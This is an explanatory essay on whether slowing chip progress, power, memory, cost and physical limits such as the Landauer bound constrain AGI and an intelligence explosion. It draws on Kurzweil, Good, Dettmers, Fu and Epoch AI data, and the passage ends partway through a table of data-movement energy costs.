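# Hardware limits on general and self-improving AI: ordinary chips, quantum computers and brain-inspired circuits

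## What is claimed about hardware and the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. In most accounts, the cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea, predicted that the singularity would happen in 2045 by extrapolating from the long-term growth in computing power.

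Sceptics have attacked the forecast on the same ground. Their claim, in its full form, has five steps:

1. Kurzweil and others forecast the singularity from exponential growth in computing power.
2. That growth is slowing, as the parts of ordinary chips approach the size of atoms.
3. The usual candidates to take over are quantum computers, which hold information in quantum states, and chips modelled on the brain.
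4. These machines have limits too, and cannot restore the old rate of growth.
5. Therefore the singularity will not come.

Most writers argue only parts of this. *Is the singularity right around the corner?*, a 2019 blog post, said that chip progress was faltering and might halt between 2020 and 2025, and that any forecast of growth beyond that point rested "more on faith than science or engineering". *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) follows nearly the same steps for quantum computers and concludes that they cannot produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* argues from "the physical reality of computation". These writers differ more in their conclusions than in their premises. Dettmers argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that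 can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, will not happen, while the blogger expected AGI eventually and doubted only runaway progress.

If the hardware trend breaks, forecasts based on it lose their support, but the singularity could still happen for some other reason. To conclude that it will not, a sceptic must also assume that an intelligence explosion requires hardware to keep growing at something like its old pace. Kurzweil's version of the singularity comes close to depending on this assumption, but an older version does not.

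### Chips, power and AI models

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying up to many billions of transistors, electrical switches that pass or block a current. Nearly all of today's chips use one transistor technology, CMOS. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Moore's law, as this became known, is an observation about the industry's transistor counts, though people often quote it for speed or price as well. It can hold for transistor count while failing for price. In the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critique of Kurzweil, the engineer and Intel board member Tsu-Jae King Liu explains that the number of transistors in a package was still rising exponentially, while the cost of each had gone up in recent generations.

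For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and needed proportionally less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor draws is roughly its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency. If every length and the voltage shrink by a factor of k, capacitance falls by k, voltage squared falls by k², and frequency can rise by k, so power per transistor falls by k². Its area also falls by k², so a chip packed with the smaller transistors runs no hotter than the old one. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising after that, but clock speeds have risen only slowly, and heat now limits how much of a chip can work at once.

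The unit of computing work in AI is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and FLOP/J is the number per joule of energy. The figures vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist mainly of a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes huge amounts of text or other data, and a procedure corrects the parameters a little each time. Running the finished model does not change them. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running takes two. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and only 2 × 10¹¹ to produce one token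 of an answer. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* gives the usual reason why chips matter so much, which is that a model's accuracy depends on its data, its parameters and the computing power that goes into it.

Moving data often takes more time and energy than doing arithmetic on it. A model's parameters are stored in memory chips and must be moved to the processor for calculation. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take on the order of a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. A model that serves a single user may have to fetch every parameter for every token, which leaves the processor idle much of the time. This is one reason for the interest in neuromorphic hardware, chips whose circuits copy features of the brain, such as having memory right beside the processing units.

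### Kurzweil's curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) predicted the end of Moore's law that sceptics announce, saying it would come no later than 2019, with transistor features a few atoms wide. Kurzweil's own projection was for price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. He plotted it for 49 machines of the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to about one. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on the curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each had followed an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and levelling off, and each time growth had picked up again with a successor. He expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits and listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as further candidates.

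Kurzweil also offered a simple model of why the curve should hold. He assumed that computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. The growth rate of W is then proportional to W itself, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of exponential growth rises too. The result depends on W's growth rate being proportional to V. If the easy ideas are found first, so that W grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of V, then W grows with the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential in the long run.

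Kurzweil, writing just before Dennard scaling failed, counted each two-year step of Moore's law as a fourfold gain, because it doubled both the number of transistors and their speed. The doubling of speed ended within a few years. In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a Science Friday interview, he still argued from the same kind of chart, which now ran from 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar in 1939 to 135 billion. That is about 54 doublings, or one roughly every year and a half. He called it a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means steady exponential growth, whereas in 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upward. He kept his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

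*Machines of Loving Grace* gives a good counterexample to the idea that a new technology always replaces one that has reached its limits. Top human speed also rose through a series of S-curves, as trains overtook horses and were followed by cars, aeroplanes and rockets. Then the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour in 1969, and the record stood for more than half a century. The example shows only that such a series can end. Deciding whether this has happened in computing requires evidence about chips.

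Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on progress in hardware, but not on hardware alone. He called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence and expected the software to come largely from detailed scans of the brain.

### Good's machine

The statistician Irving John Good had argued for an intelligence explosion decades earlier, without relying on a growth curve. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

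Good's argument doesn't include a doubling time. It would still hold if chips stopped improving on the day the first ultraintelligent machine ran, provided that the machine could find better ways to use the chips it had. Good expected great advances in miniaturisation by 1980, and he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need a vast artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel. But that hardware is for building the first machine, and the machine's skill at design drives the explosion afterwards.

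Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that happens only if each better machine makes the next improvement come quickly enough. The difficulty of further improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to make them, in which case progress would slow and stop. He also guessed that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no calculation. He was wrong to predict that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

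A third version does depend on faster chips. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs of human ability take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by the end of which speed would be infinite. Hutter grants that physics very probably rules out infinite speed, but he places today's computers very far from the physical limits. A slowdown in chip progress would weaken this version the most, because it relies on faster chips to speed up the research. It also leaves out the time needed to build factories, which faster-thinking designers would not shorten.

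### Four kinds of limit

"Limit" has at least four meanings in this debate, and an argument that establishes a limit of one kind can leave the others untouched.

There are problems that no computer can solve, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Faster chips don't change this. Computing beyond this limit is called hypercomputation, and Grabowska and Gunia treat whether quantum computers could do it as a central question. But the limit counts against superintelligence only if superintelligence would have to solve such problems, and people are intelligent without any sign of solving them.

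Other problems can be solved in principle but would take far too long in practice. Checking every possible selection from 100 items means checking about 10³⁰ cases, which would take a machine that checks 10¹⁸ per second about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only 110 items in the same time. For such problems, a better algorithm can help more than any chip, and quantum computers may help with some of them.

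Physics limits how much computing can be done with a joule of energy. The best-known bound is the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* uses this limit to argue against the singularity, and assumes that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, is impractical. Such a bound limits efficiency but not the total amount of computing, since anyone who pays for more energy can do more.

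The remaining limit is whether people can afford to build the chips, factories and power stations. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* points out that physical limits on a technology are not limits on its cost. Practice and larger factories can keep making a chip cheaper after its design has stopped improving. Progress can also stall well before it reaches physical limits if each new generation of chips costs too much to develop.

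### Three end points

Hardware bears differently on AGI, superintelligence and a runaway process, although many writers use "singularity" for any of them.

Some amount of computing power, known or not, is enough to train and run AGI, and growth matters only until someone has that amount. Slower growth therefore delays AGI. If computing power were a thousand times too small, closing the gap would take about ten doublings, or 20 years at one doubling every two years and 50 years at one every five. To rule out AGI on hardware grounds, a sceptic needs to show that the most computing power hardware can provide is less than AGI requires, which means estimating both. Cost also matters, because an AGI that is more expensive to run than the people it might replace would change little at first.

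Superintelligence has no such agreed threshold. Vinge (1993), who gave the word "singularity" its modern sense, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches". Yet superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion if AI passed the best humans in one field after another over many decades, with people doing most of the research throughout.

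In a runaway process, each round of improvement comes sooner than the one before. The process could begin below human level if AI that was good at AI research and little else sped up its own development. It could also stop soon after it began, once it had used up the gains that existing hardware allowed. Hardware limits restrict how far the process can go, but whether it can start depends on how much improvement is still possible within those limits and how hard that improvement is to find.

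## Are AI chips still improving, and how long can more of them make up the difference?

Nobody in this debate disputes that chip progress has slowed in several ways. Clock speeds have barely risen since Dennard scaling failed. New generations of transistors take longer to arrive. Intel took about two and a half years to move from its 22-nanometre process to 14 nanometres, then roughly five more to put 10-nanometre chips into volume production in 2019. (These names no longer refer to any length on the chip.) Some parts have almost stopped shrinking. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, memory cells are the same size in one of its 3-nanometre processes as in the 5-nanometre process before it. A leading chip factory cost about a billion dollars in the 1990s and costs twenty billion or more today.

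AI chips have kept improving anyway, because designers can change much more than transistor size. Most AI runs on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The research institute Epoch AI studied 47 GPUs and other AI chips released from 2010 to 2023. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, while memory capacity doubled only every four years.

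### Growth since 2023

The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The amount of computing used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

The first two rates show how much of the growth comes from higher spending. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year and buyers end up with 2.5 times as much, their spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). Company accounts show nearly the same rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has been growing at about 70% a year.

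Improvements in computing power per dollar account for a little under half of the growth in computing power sold (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44), but only about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and much of the growth comes from companies running more chips in parallel for longer. If chips had stopped improving, the same increase in chips and running time would still have multiplied training compute by about 3.4 a year, as long as somebody was willing to pay.

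The 49% estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI fitted it to only twelve quarters of sales, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, and growth was very uneven. Value for money rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI used a historical rate of about 30% in one of its own forecasts. A rate of 30% to 50% a year is a fair reading of the record, which shows no sign that improvement is stopping.

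### The case that GPUs have peaked

Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in December 2025 that GPUs had already "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He reasoned that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. For years, GPU improvements supplied that growth, so AI companies could make steady progress while their costs rose roughly in a straight line. Now the costs themselves must rise exponentially, which he thought could continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

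GPUs have become faster since 2018. Dettmers attributes this to a series of features that could each be added only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step), high-bandwidth memory, a unit for moving data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

AI chips have become faster partly by storing each number in fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the data to be moved and lets the same area of silicon do about twice as many operations. It also makes the numbers coarser, since 16 bits can represent 65,536 different values and 4 bits only 16. Neural networks tolerate this surprisingly well, so designers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1, and Dettmers, who has researched how few bits a model needs, thinks the losses would cancel out the gains.

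But every past gain was also a one-off, and Kurzweil's long curve consists of technologies that each ran out. Exhausting some tricks stops progress only if there are no others, and Dettmers's evidence that there are none is his judgement of the remaining options. The claim about 2018, however, can be checked.

Epoch AI compared NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, with the P100 of 2016. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high.

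Epoch's measure of performance removes most of the gain from smaller number formats. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600 trillion, and it gets the same score if it does 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The correction isn't perfect for the GB300, because NVIDIA gave it extra circuits for 4-bit work. Its specifications give a score of 60,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers and 40,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Using the lower score, the gain since the P100 is about 25 times.

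Starting in 2016 is also unfair to Dettmers, since the P100 had no Tensor Cores and his peak came two years later. Epoch doesn't price a chip from 2018, but NVIDIA released a version of its V100 that year with Tensor Cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. It sold for around $10,000, or $13,000 in 2025 money. Epoch's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300. With NVIDIA's published specifications, the comparison looks like this:

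| | V100 (2018) | GB300 (2025) | Increase | Increase per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-weighted operations per second, best format | 2,000 trillion | 60,000 trillion | 30× | 9× |
| The same with 16-bit numbers | 2,000 trillion | 40,000 trillion | 20× | 6× |
| Memory bandwidth (data read per second) | 0.9 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 9× | 2.8× |
| Memory capacity | 32 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 9× | 2.8× |

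The V100's price is the least certain figure here. If it was $8,000 instead of $10,000, the gain would be about sevenfold instead of ninefold. Even so, performance per dollar kept growing after 2018 rather than peaking that year, by roughly 30% to 37% a year after allowing for number formats. That comparison uses Tensor Cores on both chips. Both also have high-bandwidth memory, so that can't explain the gain either. The first three features on Dettmers's list had all reached NVIDIA's data-centre chips by 2017.

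His argument is stronger for memory. The amount of data a chip can hold and read per dollar has grown by only about 16% a year since 2018, at most half the rate for arithmetic.

### Idle hardware

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level programs for AI chips at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply within about a week, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Fu mainly argues that today's AI systems waste most of the hardware they run on. Good training runs, such as those for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing speed. When finished models answer users, the figure is often below 10%. Fu added that the models of late 2025 had come from older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips could produce.

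If training runs at 20% of the chips' peak speed, perfect software would make it five times faster. That gain can happen only once, and it equals one year of growth in frontier training at the recent rate. In practice no one reaches 100%. Doubling the figure to 40% would equal less than two years of improvement in chips.

Dettmers's point about memory also explains a good part of the waste. As transistors shrink, arithmetic improves faster than data movement, because a larger memory has to sit further away. He says designers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic units, but they couldn't supply them with data.

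The GB300 shows how this leaves a processor idle. It can do about 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers but read only 8 trillion bytes from memory, so to stay busy it must do about 625 operations for each byte it reads. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, and each token needs only two operations per parameter. The chip must therefore process about 300 tokens at once, usually by serving many users together. The V100, with 16-bit numbers, needed about 140. Serving more users helps only up to a point, because each conversation also has its own stored data, which the chip can't reuse for other users.

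So the unused capacity that Fu points to is real, but much of it is arithmetic capacity that memory can't supply with data fast enough. Dettmers and Fu kept to these positions when they debated on The MAD Podcast in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers stressed the movement of data, while Fu stressed the performance that programmers still leave unused.

Some of the evidence since then favours Fu. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new index of how fast hardware can run AI models, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6 times. If memory were holding everything back, the index should have grown more slowly than arithmetic. Dettmers had expected some gains from better connections between the chips in a rack, but he thought those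 gains would run out in 2026 or 2027.

Four-bit numbers, another of Fu's examples, have also worked. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training a large Llama model with them was 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit numbers, and that peak speed in use was three times as high. Converting the model DeepSeek-R1 to 4-bit numbers reduced its accuracy by about 1%. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in these results. Four-bit numbers are also the last item on Dettmers's list of tricks.

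A year has passed since Dettmers forecast one or two more years of scaling. He had also written that the last generation of significant improvements had essentially arrived. Epoch AI found some hints that growth in computing power sold had slowed since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of chips. NVIDIA has since begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, which those figures don't include. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin chip reads 22 terabytes a second from memory, nearly three times as much as a GB300.

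His general claim has held up better. On Epoch AI's index of model ability, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computing behind them has grown exponentially. This fits his description of linear progress from exponential resources. However, a point on such an index has no fixed practical value, so ten more could matter a little or a great deal. He also uses this claim against the idea of self-improving AI, which is a separate argument. For hardware, the claim means that AI builders have to keep multiplying their chips.

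### What holds up production

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. TSMC makes the processors on discs of silicon called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of any one part limits the number of finished chips.

Packaging ran short first. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four leading American designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by adding capacity, which rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses.

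Memory ran short next, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines. Memory made up about half the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds by the end of 2025, partly because designers put more of it on each chip. The growing share also seems to reflect Dettmers's problem, since memory is the part that improves most slowly.

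Processors have been easier to get than packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Phones and PCs took most of the rest, and AI companies can outbid their makers. If AI's use of wafers grew as fast as its spending, by a factor of 1.7 a year, and total output stayed the same, AI would need every advanced wafer in the world after about four years. New factories would have to open well before then, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that building one from scratch takes four to five years.

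Shortages are already affecting customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. If demand grows faster than supply, renting computing power can become more expensive even while new chips give buyers more performance per dollar.

Production of some AI chips is still rising quickly. The total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The packaging shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, but the memory shortage that followed will probably last about three years.

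### Power, and a forecast to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That would be about as large a step up from the models of 2024 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, given the supply of electric power, chips and data, and given latency, the delay as chips wait for one another. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. Latency would stop growth only somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

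Two years after the forecast, training compute is ahead of schedule. Growth of four times a year to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 implies about 2 × 10²⁶ in 2025 and 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

AI companies publish little about their newest models, so for 2026 the hardware is a better guide to the size of training runs. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip from 2022 that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 100 days at 30% of its peak, it would do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ at Fu's 20%. Either figure is at least three times the amount needed to match the forecast for 2026, though nobody has reported a run of this size.

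The forecast was less accurate about which obstacles would come first. Packaging and memory limited the supply of chips in 2024 and 2025, before power stopped the largest projects. Developers have found electricity faster than many people expected. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electric power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. At those rates, electric power rises by a factor of 2.3 a year and computing power by a factor of 3.3, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. How far such gains can go depends on the physics of ordinary chips, but at present they are much too small to keep electricity use from growing.

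AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes around two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 should already be visible in permits and satellite images. Meta's Hyperion, the largest that Epoch knows of, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no other site surpasses it before then, the doubling time for the largest data centre's computing power will have lengthened from seven months to about eleven.

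Longer construction times could slow the growth of computing power further. Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished product. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes no time, buying tens of thousands takes six months, and building a very large site with its own power plant takes two to three years. Investors want to see a return on one step before they pay for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. In Epoch's example, a company starts with $15 billion worth of computing and expands it 2.2-fold each year. It would own a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030 if that rate held, but only by about 2035 with the delays. The reasoning is sound, and I think most builders would agree, but the slowdown has yet to appear.

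Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year and Anthropic's has been quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Money

According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing 1.7 times a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. No investment boom has come near that. Growth at this rate can last a few more years, but it can't last a decade unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

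AI spending is already straining the finances of the largest cloud companies. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. At Amazon, the cash left over after investment fell from about $26 billion a year to $1.2 billion. The five largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses grows by 23%. Epoch AI projected that investment would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Alphabet raised $85 billion this way, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*. In August, Epoch concluded from Anthropic's plans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

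Suppliers have more reason to hesitate to expand than AI companies do. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that makers of turbines, copper wire and electrical equipment would need new factories too, which at their usual profit margins pay off only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Many of these firms lost money in earlier booms.

The leading AI companies can put off the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15% to 20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's total. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its spending each year, even with better chips.

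### Growth on a flat budget

If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as chips improved. The difference is easiest to see in the time it takes to grow tenfold:

| Growth per year | What it corresponds to | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Frontier training since 2020 | 1.4 years |
| 2.5× | Computing power sold since 2024 | 2.5 years |
| 1.49× | Flat spending, chips improving as they have since 2023 | 5.8 years |
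| 1.3× | Flat spending, chips improving at the older rate | 8.8 years |

For frontier training compute, the fall in growth from 5 times to 1.49 times a year is a fourfold slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, reaches a similar result by a different method. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so another advance like the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

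Growth in the world's total stock of AI computing power would slow more gradually, because new chips add to the old ones. Suppose sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then freezes, and nobody retires a chip. With chips improving by 49% a year, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and is about 13 times as large after five years. On the old trend, it would have been almost 100 times as large. If chips stopped improving as well, the stock would still be four times as large after five years.

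A frozen budget might also slow the improvement of chips. NVIDIA and its suppliers fund research from sales, which have been growing very quickly, and with flat sales they could afford less of it. Competition would push the other way, at least for a time, by lowering prices. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as a GB300, largely because Google pays little more than the cost of production while NVIDIA's customers also pay for its profits. Cutting those profits would make chips cheaper without any advance in technology, though this could happen only once.

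## How far can ordinary chips go before physics stops them?

Computing power can grow on a fixed supply of electricity only if chips do more arithmetic per joule. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. A bit of unknown value may be in either of two states, and erasure forces it into one, which reduces its disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses, which they do by absorbing heat.

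At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

How much arithmetic that allows depends on how many bits each operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates ten bits for 8-bit arithmetic. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and gives out one, which erases eight bits, and the other two bits allow for intermediate results. The ceiling is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform roughly 10¹³, more than six orders of magnitude fewer.

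Ten erased bits per operation is only a guess. It could be too low, because a standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 320 logic gates, and if every gate erases one bit per operation, the ceiling drops to about 10¹⁸. It could also be too high, because no law of physics requires the eight bits to be erased. A computer can keep its inputs, and a neural network will reuse its parameters anyway. Even the lower ceiling is 100,000 times above today's chips, so the Landauer limit is a weak argument against a singularity in the near future.

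Cooling the chip doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin can release 75 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but a perfect refrigerator would use enough electricity to cancel the gain exactly, and real ones need several times more. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C and uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit for that temperature. The bit's developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips, but that figure leaves out the cooling. A typical refrigerator at that temperature uses about 330 joules of energy to remove one joule of heat, which would cut the advantage to about 3,000-fold. That is still a large gain, but the device is a single memory bit and far from a complete computer.

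### Transistors and wires

CMOS chips will stop improving long before they reach the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated where this will happen for digital chips that store bits as electric charge, lose the energy of that charge at every switch, and keep memory separate from logic. They assumed 4-bit numbers to make the estimate generous.

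Ho and colleagues started with the energy needed to switch one transistor. Heat jostles electrons, and the chance that one jumps a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a barrier of kT ln 2 fails half the time. A chip with 80 billion transistors and 1.8 billion clock cycles a second has over 10²⁰ chances of failure every second, so limiting errors to one a second requires a barrier of about 46 kT, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues allowed a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, while a gate today uses at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

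They next estimated how many transistors switch during each operation. A compact circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, or 30 per operation. Real chips also need transistors to direct the work. NVIDIA's H100 seems to have about ten times as many transistors as its multipliers alone would need, so they set the upper figure at 3,000 switches per operation. The transistors alone would then allow between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

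Each switch also charges or discharges a wire. The energy this takes is the wire's capacitance per metre, times its length, times the square of the voltage:

- **Capacitance** has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, because making a wire thinner barely reduces it. Ho and colleagues allowed for anything from no improvement to a tenfold one.
- **Length** is now around 240 nanometres per transistor. They thought smaller transistors could bring it down to between 12.5 and 190.
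- **Voltage** is about 0.7 volts, and they allowed 0.1 to 0.6. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for reliable logic.

With these inputs, the wires alone would allow between 2 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

Finally, transistors leak power even when switched off. In an older design, 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts. The same number of the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s would leak about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues ignored leakage, though it would matter again at very low voltages.

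They then drew random values from each range and added up the energy. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

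The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The true uncertainty is larger because the ranges are themselves judgements.

### The cost of moving data

With middle values for every input, wires and transistors would use about the same energy at the limit. On present chips, moving data costs far more than logic. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire needs about as much as it ever did at the same voltage, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. Ho and colleagues collected typical figures, given here in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

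| Step | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from a memory chip | about 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

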